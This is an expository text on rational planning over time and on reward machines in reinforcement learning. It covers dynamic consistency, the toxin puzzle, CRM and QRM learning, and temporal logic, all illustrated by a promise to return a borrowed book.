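Broome proposed distinguishing outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On this principle, the state should include the promise but not the colour of the bag. But applying the principle requires a judgement about what matters, which the axioms don't provide. Filipović adds that the judgement can be circular. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home only because he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains he had refused to climb. To know whether this feeling justifies distinguishing two outcomes, we must already know whether it is reasonable for him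 to care about it.

Extra distinctions use memory and experience in reinforcement learning, though not in ethics, so a modeller has a practical reason to stop adding them. But the resources a distinction requires don't reliably indicate its moral importance. A promise made ten years ago may still bind even if it takes a lot of memory to store.

Fixing the state also makes a model testable. If the only record of the past is one flag for the promise, then under the model Ann must treat every promised book alike, and we could observe her doing otherwise. Such observations can't refute someone who says only that *some* state would make her preferences Markov. Critics of Markov rewards can prove limits only for particular states, and a defender may say those are the wrong ones.

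Filipović would rather keep the coarse descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some areas of life. By analogy, memorylessness would be a reasonable requirement for escaping from a maze but not for keeping promises. Designers who accepted this would still want to use dynamic programming, which needs a Markov reward, so they would probably add the flag anyway.

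## Should an agent keep to a plan it would no longer choose?

A flag in the state can record that Ann made a promise on Monday, but such a record doesn't determine whether she should carry out a plan she made on Monday if she no longer wants to on Friday. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the plan itself gives her a reason to do so. The dispute also affects which goals dynamic programming can handle, because the method assumes that an agent will still want to carry out its plan later.

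### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that on Monday Ann can borrow Ben's book or leave it with him. If she borrows it, she can return it or keep it on Friday. By then she will be halfway through, and she will want to finish it more than she wants to return it.

| Ending | Ann's view on Monday | Ann's view on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| borrows it and returns it | best | worse |
| leaves it with Ben | second best | no longer possible |
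| borrows it and keeps it | worst | better |

What she does depends on how she deals with the change:

- A *naive* chooser does whatever looks best at each moment. She borrows the book, meaning to return it, and then keeps it.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and rules out any plan that she won't carry out. She leaves the book with Ben.
- A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan on Monday and carries it out on Friday, although she would then rather keep the book.

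Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts that the economist Peter Hammond drew a tree of the same shape in 1976 for a person tempted to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop, but once addicted will not want to stop. Resolute choice looks doubtful here, since an addict, almost by definition, cannot stop at will. It is more realistic for Ann, because people often return books they would like to keep.

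### Planning a gamble and then facing it

Ann's promise gives her a reason on Friday that has nothing to do with planning, so a case that involves nobody else is a better test. The Allais gambles provide one, in the two-stage form that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave them in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8:55 Ann announces what she will do if she draws a white ball, and at 9:00 she draws. If the ball is white, then at 9:05 she can have $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it is orange, she gets a prize she knew about in advance.

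| Prize for an orange ball | Planning to take the million gives | Planning to gamble gives | Common preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | take the million |
| nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | gamble |

At 9:05 Ann's options are the same in both rows. If she would then take the million, she abandons her plan in the bottom row, and if she would gamble, she abandons her plan in the top row. She can keep both plans only if her choice at 9:05 depends on the prize for a ball she didn't draw.

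### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Hammond argued in the 1980s that a person whose choices depend only on their consequences must maximise expected utility. His argument needs three premises about decision trees:

- *Consistency*: Ann does at each point what she planned to do there.
- *Reduction*: she judges a plan only by its final outcomes and their probabilities.
- *Separability*: she chooses at each point as she would if she faced the remaining options afresh.

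Suppose Ann prefers A to B in a direct choice. By separability, she will also choose A after a lottery that leads to this choice with probability *p* and otherwise gives her Q. By consistency, she must plan to choose A. By reduction, she must then prefer "A with probability *p*, otherwise Q" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise Q". Since this holds for any *p* above zero and any Q, her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. With the other standard axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then gives her a utility for each outcome.

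Hammond called his principle "consequentialism", though it differs from the moral theory of that name. He concluded that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour, as Edward McClennen quotes him in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen broke the principle into smaller conditions, and separability is the one that does most to exclude the common Allais preferences. People with those preferences must give up one of the three premises, and the three kinds of chooser give up different ones:

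| Chooser | Gives up | At 9:05, if orange paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| naive | consistency | planned to gamble, takes the million |
| sophisticated | reduction | planned to take the million, takes it |
| resolute | separability | planned to gamble, gambles |

The sophisticated chooser still prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. She would choose the 10 percent chance if she could do so in a single step, but she rejects a plan with the same odds because she expects to abandon it halfway.

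Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, had people choose between bets on an urn before and after they received a signal. Most people who were indifferent to unknown probabilities satisfied both consistency and separability, while most who disliked them violated at least one.

### The price of looking ahead

McClennen defended resolute choice on the ground that it can bring better results. Suppose that Ann prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Many people have both preferences. She can now choose between two lotteries:

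- The *simple* lottery gives $2,401 with a probability of 34 percent and $1 otherwise.
- The *open* lottery gives nothing with a probability of 66 percent. Otherwise she may choose between $2,400 for certain and the 33/34 chance of $2,500.

At the start, Ann most prefers to enter the open lottery and gamble, which gives her a 33 percent overall chance of $2,500. A naive Ann enters it but takes the $2,400 when she reaches the choice, which leaves her a dollar worse off than the simple lottery would have in every case. A sophisticated Ann foresees this and takes the simple lottery. A resolute Ann enters the open lottery and gambles, so only she gets the prospect that all three preferred at the start.

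The lost dollar is a strong objection to naive choice because Ann regrets it from any point of view. The case against sophisticated choice is weaker. The resolute Ann does better by the preferences she had at the start, but when she gambles she gives up a sure $2,400 that she would by then prefer. McClennen has to show that her earlier preferences should take priority. A defender of separability can also deny that Ann could ever have followed the resolute plan, since on that view people always end up choosing as if they were starting afresh.

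### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected separability for a different reason. He thought it assumed what was in dispute. Someone whose preferences violate independence already cares about how the parts of a gamble combine, so there is no reason to expect her to disregard the other parts once chance has ruled them out. A risk that Ann ran but that came to nothing is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not because it has become irrelevant, in a phrase of his that Gul and Lantto (1990) quote in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. At 9:05 she should therefore still compare the whole gambles she compared at 8:55, and the plan is still best.

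Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. This preference violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as each of them. The daughter wins the toss. The son then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. Most mothers would refuse because he has already had his chance.

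Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the mother is right to honour the toss. If she tosses again only when the daughter wins, the son's overall chance is three-quarters and the daughter's is one-quarter. The toss gave both children an equal chance, which is valuable, and she would destroy that by ignoring the result. Bradley and Stefánsson think she should honour it even when doing so has a downside. Suppose the toss slightly spoils the treat, and a third child could have had it whole. Once the coin has landed, giving that child the treat may seem more efficient, but the first two would then never have had a real chance.

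People often do toss again. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) had people divide lottery tickets between two households. Household A already held ten red tickets, and most people gave all ten blue ones to B. When they then learned that the winning ticket was blue, they tended to redivide the blue tickets equally, which raised A's overall chance to 75 percent. About 40 percent preferred to commit in advance, and about 30 percent preferred to stay free to revise. But the people most likely to revise were also disproportionately likely to want that freedom, so Andreoni and colleagues doubt that most of them saw revising as a lapse. They think the most common approach is to follow a simple rule of treating people equally whenever there is something to divide. This rule depends only on the tickets that can still win, so following it requires no memory of the earlier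 division.

Machina's reply is more convincing for the mother's case than for choices about money. Her son really did have a chance, and it is easy to see why that matters to him and his sister. It is less clear why a prize that Ann failed to win at 9:00 should affect her choice at 9:05. The reply also needs to limit which past risks count, or Ann's choice may depend on lotteries she entered years ago.

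### Intentions and resolutions

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks plans matter because people with limited time use them to organise their lives. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as more than a strong desire. Once Ann intends to visit Ben on Friday, she stops weighing whether to go, starts thinking about trains and turns down other invitations. Intentions can organise people's lives in this way only if they are fairly stable, so there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing has gone wrong with it.

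Keeping to a plan helps most when two options are incommensurable in Raz's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes an example from John Broome in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and we suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are two such options. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may reasonably turn back. But together these choices are plainly worse than never setting out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Abraham could avoid this outcome by keeping to his plan, but he would then have to sacrifice Isaac.

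Bratman also asks how the agent will view the decision to keep or drop the plan once the plan is over. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up always looks worthwhile, yet the highest settings are agony. Bratman's advice is to choose a stopping point and keep to it, since anyone who keeps adjusting the plan will regret it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the man needs no particular plan. He only has to stop somewhere reasonable, just as someone with a memo to finish must stop browsing the web in time, though no single second of browsing makes the memo late.

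Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) discusses *resolutions*, which are intentions people form to withstand temptations they expect. Philosophers had usually described weakness of will as acting against one's better judgement, but Holton describes it as giving up a resolution too readily. A man who has resolved to stop smoking may sincerely judge, when someone offers him a cigarette, that one won't hurt. If he smokes it, he is weak-willed on Holton's account but not on the usual one, since he is acting on his judgement at that moment. A habit of not reopening the question helps him keep his resolution. Holton thinks such a habit can be rational even though it will sometimes keep people from changing their minds when they should.

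### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, separates the benefit of forming a plan from the benefit of carrying it out. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and by the afternoon you will already have the money or not. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

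Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness −5. You would accept both, for a total of 95. But tomorrow afternoon, drinking will add −5 and not drinking will add 0, whether or not you have the money. If you know tonight that you will see it this way, you can't really intend to drink, so you don't get paid.

David Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person would drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier applies the same idea to assurances. Suppose a neighbour will help Ann move house this week only if he believes that she will help him next week. Being helped is a gain of 5, and helping is a loss of 2. By next week Ann will already have had her help, so helping him will only lose her 2. Gauthier says she should still help, because giving the assurance and keeping it gains her 3 overall, while never giving it gains her 0. By the same test, she should not carry out a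 threat that has failed. If she threatened to do something that would lose her 4 and the neighbour ignored her, carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

Bratman disagrees about the toxin. The smoker who gives in will probably wish he hadn't, but someone who has the million and pours the toxin away will be glad. Later regret is therefore a reason to keep a resolution against temptation, but not a reason to drink the toxin, and on Bratman's view a clear-headed person still cannot get the million.

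### Rule worship and sunk costs

The obvious objection is that a plan is only a means. J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule worship" because they would follow a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good, and a resolute chooser seems to treat her plans the same way. She may also seem to commit the sunk-cost error, like someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket.

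Bratman and Holton can answer that the objection assumes the person has calmly reconsidered. Usually nothing new has come up except the temptation, which is a poor reason to trust the latest judgement over the earlier one. Reconsidering also takes time, and people who reconsider everything finish little. These points defend a general habit of keeping to plans, but they don't show that Ann should carry out a plan she has reconsidered with a clear head and found worse. In later work Bratman suggests that plans may put pressure on her to change her present preferences, rather than to act against them.

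Gauthier and McClennen reply that we should assess ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and that people who keep to good plans do better. But a useful way of thinking can still produce irrational acts. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Critics of Gauthier can likewise say that drinking the toxin is irrational, even if it is rational to be someone who would drink it.

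The comparison with sunk costs is less damaging, because a past event can matter without being a cost that one is trying in vain to recover. The price of the ticket can't make the rest of the film any better, but the mother's coin toss changes what she would be doing if she now gave the treat to her son. She would be taking it from the child who won it fairly.

### When reoptimising never conflicts with the plan

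Dynamic programming depends on a principle that the mathematician Richard Bellman stated in the 1950s. Whatever state an optimal policy has led to, the rest of the policy is optimal from there. The best value V(s) of a state *s* therefore satisfies

V(s) = the highest, over actions, of E[r + γ·V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what may happen. A program can work backwards from the last step, settling each choice before it looks at the one before. This is how a sophisticated chooser reasons, but Bellman's principle adds that the result is also the best plan from the start. Resolve is then unnecessary, since an agent that chooses afresh at every step will do what it planned.

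A fixed utility for whole histories has the same property if the agent remembers the history. The value of a plan is then

Σ P(h)·E[u | h, choice at h]

where the sum runs over the histories *h* that can lead to a given choice. Each choice affects only its own term, so the best plan includes the best choice after every history that may occur. Ann's utilities were 1 for returning the borrowed book and 0 for keeping it. On Friday she needs to remember the promise, and then 1 is still more than 0. The mother needs no resolve either if she gives a higher utility to "the daughter wins the toss and gets the treat" than to "the daughter wins the toss and her brother gets the treat". Bradley and Stefánsson note that this saves the principle that only consequences matter in form, though perhaps not in spirit.

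Gul and Lantto describe a weaker condition for working backwards. Suppose two plans for getting to work are equally good and better than any others: drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. The condition requires that driving if it rains and walking if it's sunny be just as good. The preference for a varied diet violates it, because mixing the two good diets produced a bad one. Gul and Lantto proved that, given consistency and two mild assumptions, the condition holds exactly when a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them. Some preferences that violate independence meet the condition, but the mother's do not if outcomes are described only by who gets the treat.

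Other objectives fail for different reasons. Someone who counts today's rewards in full and all later ones at half prefers, on Thursday, 10 on Saturday to 6 on Friday (5 against 3). On Friday the preference reverses, because the 6 now counts in full (6 against 5). The delivery firm that limits its accident risk to 2 percent plans to have the van driven fast if a coin toss sends it out, but rejects fast driving once the van is sent out. Models of dislike for unknown probabilities also have problems, and Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that one of them allows both consistency and separability in fewer situations than one might expect.

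The *mean-variance* objective, common in finance, is the average return minus a penalty for variance, which measures how far returns spread around that average. Suppose the penalty is a tenth of the variance. Ann gets 20 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she chooses between 4 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9.

| After tails, Ann | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|
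| takes 4 | 12 − 6.4 = 5.6 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| gambles on 1 or 9 | 12.5 − 6.425 = 6.075 | 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 |

Before the toss, she prefers the gamble because it raises her average payoff after tails from 4 to 5. This brings it closer to the 20 she would get for heads, which reduces the overall variance by nearly as much as the gamble adds. After tails, she can no longer get the 20, so that offset is gone and she prefers the 4. Remembering the toss perfectly doesn't help, because her objective gives a different ranking before and after it.

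She can remove the conflict by fixing the average from her best plan, 12.5, as a target, scoring each final total *g* as g − (g − 12.5)²/10, and maximising the average score. After tails, taking 4 scores −3.225 and gambling scores −2.225 on average, so she gambles as planned. The target is easy to include in the state, but after tails the best average she can still get is 5, and someone choosing afresh would ask why she should measure herself against 12.5. If a designer builds 12.5 into the reward, a learning program will gamble without needing any resolve, because the designer has already chosen the target.

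## How does a reward machine work?

Adding Ann's promise to the state means storing a record of it and specifying when the record changes and how it affects the reward. A *reward machine* is a standard way to write down these rules. It has a finite number of states, moves between them as events happen, and outputs a reward at every step.

### The parts of the machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refine a definition that they first proposed in 2018. The simple form of the machine works on a fixed list of possible events and has five parts:

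- a finite set of *machine states*
- a *start state*
- a set of *terminal states*, which end the task (this set may be empty)
- a *transition rule* δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state from the current one, *u*, and the set σ of events that have just happened
- a *reward rule* δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward from the same two things.

In the general form, each machine state has its own Markov reward r(s, a, s′), so the reward can also depend on details that the events leave out, such as how much force a robot uses.

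The events come from a separate *labelling function* L(s, a, s′), which maps the latest step to the set of events that happened in it. The function needs no memory because the machine state stores the relevant history.

In the borrowed-book example, four events matter: Ann promises to return the book, accepts it as a gift, hands it over, or keeps it when Ben comes to the door. Two machine states are enough, "nothing owed", which is the start state, and "return owed":

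| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | promise | return owed | 0 |
| nothing owed | gift | nothing owed | 0 |
| nothing owed | hands it over | nothing owed | −1 |
| nothing owed | keeps it | nothing owed | 0 |
| return owed | hands it over | nothing owed | 0 |
| return owed | keeps it | return owed | −1 |

The other combinations can't occur, since Ann can't borrow a book she already has. The rewards are penalties for the wrong act because the story may go on. If returning a loan earned a reward of 1, Ann could collect it repeatedly by borrowing and returning the same book.

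### Two histories, step by step

Suppose that Ann hands the book over, once after borrowing it and once after receiving it as a gift:

| History | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, step 1 | promise | return owed | 0 |
| Loan, step 2 | hands it over | nothing owed | 0 |
| Gift, step 1 | gift | nothing owed | 0 |
| Gift, step 2 | hands it over | nothing owed | −1 |

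With γ = 0.9, the first history has a return of 0 and the second has a return of −0.9. Keeping the loan also has a return of −0.9, and keeping the gift has a return of 0, so the two better histories have higher returns than the two worse ones.

The reward for the second step differs between the two histories, so it isn't Markov over the location of the book. It is Markov over pairs of a world state *s* and a machine state *u*. These pairs are the states of the *product MDP*, whose transition probabilities are

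p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, and the reward depends only on these and the next world state. The book story has four pairs, one of which, "book with Ben, return owed", never occurs. Earlier, r(hand over) had to be both larger and smaller than r(keep). The product MDP avoids this contradiction by giving each action a separate reward depending on whether a return is owed. When one is owed, handing over earns 0 and keeping earns −1, and these rewards are swapped when nothing is owed.

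A machine with only one state adds nothing to the world state, so in the general form it is just a Markov reward.

### Learning with the machine

Since the product MDP is an ordinary MDP, any standard learning method works on it. One of the simplest is *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action *a* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

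r + γ · the highest q(s′, u′, a′) over the next actions a′.

The machine state doesn't affect which environment state an action leads to, and the machine's rules give the reward for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use both facts in a method called *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM. After each real step, the program works out what the reward and next machine state would have been from every other machine state, and learns from these as well.

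Suppose Ann returns a loan. The program records "return owed, hands it over, reward 0". CRM adds the experience "nothing owed, hands it over, reward −1", so the program learns that returning gifts is a mistake, although Ann has never returned one. A robot that wanders into an office before it has fetched the coffee still learns the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, as long as the program tries every action infinitely often in every pair of environment state and machine state.

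An earlier method, *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM), has one learner for each machine state and updates them all after every step. When the value estimates are stored in a table, QRM makes exactly the same updates as CRM. With neural networks the two can differ, because QRM trains a small network for each machine state, while CRM trains one larger network for all of them.

The machine can also supply intermediate rewards, a technique called *reward shaping*, which helps when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the best policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone, as if the agent could bring about any event at will.

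For example, a robot might earn 1 for delivering coffee to an office without breaking a decoration. With γ = 0.9, having the coffee is worth 1 by this calculation, and not having it yet is worth 0.9. Setting Φ to minus these values, and to 0 once the task has ended, gives an uneventful step a reward of 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 before the robot has the coffee and 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 afterward, so uneventful steps earn more once it has the coffee.

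Breaking a decoration at the start now has a reward of 0.9, but this is no better than wandering around forever without coffee, which also has a return of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Delivering the coffee has a higher return than either. The added terms cancel along a history, much as the intermediate utilities do in the change-in-utility reward, so every history that starts without coffee gains the same 0.9.

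### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning on the product MDP. They also tried a hierarchical method, which learns one skill, such as "get the coffee", for each edge of the machine, and a policy for choosing between skills.

| Domain | Tasks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid | four errands, such as delivering coffee and mail | CRM soon found the best policies; the hierarchical method was faster at first but ended up slightly worse |
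| Minecraft-like grid | ten recipes, such as getting iron and wood in either order, then using a factory | same pattern, with a much larger gap to ordinary learning |
| Water world | touching moving coloured balls in a given order | CRM did best; shaping didn't help |
| Simulated cheetah, back and forth | as many laps as possible in 1,000 steps | CRM averaged 9 laps, the hierarchical method about 6 |
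| Simulated cheetah, one way | reaching a distant point | the hierarchical method did best; CRM was unreliable |

The hierarchical method fell behind because it completes each stage as fast as possible without regard to the next one. Its cheetah ran past the turning point at full speed, while the CRM cheetah learned to slow down before reaching it. Ordinary learning was still no better than random at the laps after 30 million steps. CRM helped little on the one-way run, where imagining a different machine state rarely reveals a reward the agent hasn't already found.

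Reusing experience saves steps in the world but takes more computing. In the office grid, CRM raised the average running time for a single task from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds. For all ten recipes together, it raised the average from 1.3 to 49 minutes. The tests used small simulated worlds, hand-written machines and perfect detection of events.

Later work has further reduced the number of steps needed for learning. Trapasso and colleagues, whose method learns only once where each move leads, tested it in a maze with two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the farther machine earned a reward of 1,000, while coffee from the nearer one earned 1. QRM spent a long time settled on the nearer machine and needed about 9.9 million steps to match the optimal policy. Their method needed about 20,000, or 5,600 if it also had the reward machine's rules and reused each experience as CRM does. But it has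 to store a model of the environment, which is easiest when the environment has a limited number of distinct states.

### Return as many books as you borrowed

A reward machine tracks the past only through its current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues state the resulting limit in terms of *regular expressions*, which are patterns built from single steps by joining patterns, choosing between them and repeating them any number of times. Reward machines can express exactly those history-dependent rewards that depend on the past only through which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches.

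Ann's debt to Ben passes this test because she owes a return after any history of the form "anything, then a promise, then any number of steps without a hand-over". The order of an insult and an apology also passes the test.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. Suppose a library lends any number of books, Ann has to return as many as she borrowed, and the world state records only that she is at the desk. If the machine has ten states, then at least two of the eleven histories in which she borrows 0 to 10 books must end in the same machine state. Say these are borrowing 3 books and borrowing 7. If she now returns 3 and leaves, the machine goes through the same states and outputs the same rewards after that in both cases, even though she has returned everything in one and still has 4 books in the other. The same argument works for a machine of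 any finite size.

If the library lends at most five books at a time, six machine states are enough to track how many are still owed. But if the designer assumes too low a limit, the machine can give wrong rewards. For example, a machine that counts to nine and treats any larger number as nine will clear Ann's debt after she has returned only nine of her twelve books.

### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a *stack*, a pile of symbols that can grow without limit but changes only at the top. In the library example, the machine adds a symbol when Ann borrows a book and removes one when she returns a book, so the stack is empty when she has returned them all. A stack also records the order in which symbols were added, so the machine can express a task such as finding treasure in a maze and going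 back along exactly the same path.

The policy now has to take the stack into account, which can make learning much harder. In a maze with four directions, 20-step paths can produce about a trillion different stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that use only the top few symbols. The top symbol is enough for retracing a path, because it determines the next move. In their experiments, an agent that could see only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of up to 20 by 20 cells, while one that could see the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, 5 by 5.

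The top symbol is not always enough. It shows that Ann still owes a book, but if she has to choose a bag before going to the library, she needs to know how many she owes. Varricchione and colleagues found the same in a task where agents had to request the right amount of soap for a pile of paint stains. Only the agent that saw the whole stack did as well as possible.

One stack also can't keep two independent counts. If Ann borrows from two libraries and returns the books in any order, the machine needs something like the *counting reward automata* that Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024, which have several counters. With two or more, they can express any pattern that a computer with unlimited memory can recognise. But counters are clumsy for storing a path, because the whole path has to be encoded as one number that grows about fourfold with every step. Agents with counters learned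 the treasure maze task only in the smallest maze, if at all.

### Noisy rewards and deadlines

Each edge of an ordinary reward machine has a fixed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets an edge have a probability distribution over rewards instead. In the paper's example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum, and sells the ore at a price that varies with purity and the market.

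An agent that already has the machine needs only the average rewards to find its best policy. Two machines with the same averages after every sequence of events have the same best policy, just as Ann's was the same whether she was penalised for the risk of rain or for the ruined book. The reward distributions matter when a program has to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. If those rewards are noisy, ordinary methods either find no machine that fits or find a huge one that fits the noise.

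The program must be given in advance how far a reward can stray from its average, and it can't distinguish two rewards when noise could make one look like the other. For example, if one reward varies between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1, any value of the first could also come from the second.

Deadlines can require many machine states. If Ann has promised to return the book within 14 days, an ordinary machine needs a state for each day that has passed, unless the world state includes the date. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) put the timing into the events instead, using *signal temporal logic*, a language for timed conditions on measured quantities, such as "the speed stays above 25 for 15 steps".

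In one task, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart while driving to a region on the left and then to one on the right. Each step had a reward of 1, which rose to 2 once the cart had reached the left region and to 10 while it was in the right one. Some agents stayed on the left and collected 2 per step. The researchers then added a second machine that ended the attempt if the cart spent 300 steps in a row on the left. With it, all ten training runs eventually reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without it stayed near 800.

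The labelling function now depends on the history, so the world state and machine state may no longer be enough to determine the reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues reduce the problem by using conditions that cover short periods and letting the agent observe how close each condition is to being met, but something still has to count the 14 days.

### What the agent has to remember

A reward machine records what the reward depends on, but the agent may need to remember more than that to earn the reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) studies agents that have to remember the past with a neural network, without access to a machine state. In one task, the agent follows an invisible path, and any step off it sends the agent back to the start. The only reward is 1 for reaching a visible goal. A machine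 with a single state can reproduce this reward, but an agent that forgets where it went wrong will rarely reach the goal.

In one task, agents received a bonus for seeing things that were new in the current attempt. The bonus raised the success rate of one type of network from 17 to 63 percent, but that of another only from 14 to 17 percent. The success rate of an agent without memory fell from 6 percent to zero. Exploring was useful only to agents that could retain what they found. In another task, where the agent saw a fixed list of symbols and had to repeat it backwards, the bonus made almost no difference because there was nothing to explore.

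They also tried a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the invisible path. The best policy stayed the same, because an agent that knows the path never leaves it. But without the bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero, as the agents learned to stay where they were safe. The machine for the borrowed book has a similar weakness. Ann gets 0 whether she handles every loan and gift correctly or never takes a book, so an agent that learns from its mistakes may settle on never promising anything. A reward for reading the book would give her a reason to borrow it.

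Hidden information can also make a finite reward machine inadequate. Malegaonkar and colleagues describe a task with only three hidden states for which a machine that relies on the agent's observations would need infinitely many states.

### When the labelling function is wrong

Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that the labelling function is always right, and acknowledged that this is unrealistic for many real problems. A labelling mistake can affect the rewards for many later steps. If the function misses Ann's promise, the machine stays in "nothing owed", and she then gets a penalty for returning the loan and none for keeping it, however many times Ben comes to the door. With a Markov reward, a misread step distorts only the reward for that step.

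One remedy is to track the probability of each machine state. Suppose one in ten of the books Ann takes home is a loan, and a detector reports a promise for 90 percent of loans and, mistakenly, for 10 percent of gifts. Out of 100 books, it reports 9 real promises and 9 false ones. After a report, the probability that Ann owes a return is therefore one half, and handing the book over has the same expected penalty as keeping it. Without a report, the probability is 1 in 82, and she should keep the book.

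*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses such probabilities in a system where a language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task in ordinary language. A model that can interpret images serves as the labelling function. The machine includes facts about which events must happen before others, so it can ignore some labelling mistakes. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can be opened, a false report that it is open has no effect while the machine is in a state where the drawer is locked. In three simulated domains, the system succeeded more often than other methods that get rewards from models that interpret images.

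Mistaken reports can also cause programs that infer the machine from experience to infer the wrong one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for these mistakes when inferring the machine. Agents using this method did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory.

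*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes reward machines that need no separate labelling function. It notes that ordinary reward machines can't represent even Markov tasks without a suitable labelling function. This is true of simple reward machines, where the reward depends on the world only through the events that the labelling function reports.

Even an error-free detector reports only the events on the designer's list, and the list for the borrowed book has no event for Ben releasing Ann from her promise. The designer could fix this by adding one, with an edge back to "nothing owed", but the labelling function would then have to detect a release, which Ben might give with a wave of his hand.

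## What does temporal logic add to rewards, and at what cost?

The designer of a reward machine has to choose its states, transitions and rewards. It is often easier to write a condition that the whole history should meet, such as "Ann returns every book she borrows", and let a program build the machine. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a language for such conditions, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking software. The drawback is that for most such goals, nobody can say in advance how much experience an agent will need to learn them.

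### Writing the promise as a formula

An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "Ann promises to return the book". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and with four operators about time:

- X a ("next"): *a* is true at the next step
- G a ("always"): *a* is true now and at every later step
- F a ("eventually"): *a* is true now or at some later step
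- a U b ("until"): *b* is true now or later, and *a* is true at every step before that.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, express the goals of some standard test problems in temporal logic. Balancing a pole is G up, or "always up", and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up, or "eventually always up".

Ann's promise becomes

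G (promises → F hands over)

so a hand-over has to follow every promise sooner or later. A second formula, G (accepts gift → G not hands over), covers the gift. In the borrowed-book example, the two better histories satisfy both formulas and the two worse ones each violate one, although the state records only where the book is.

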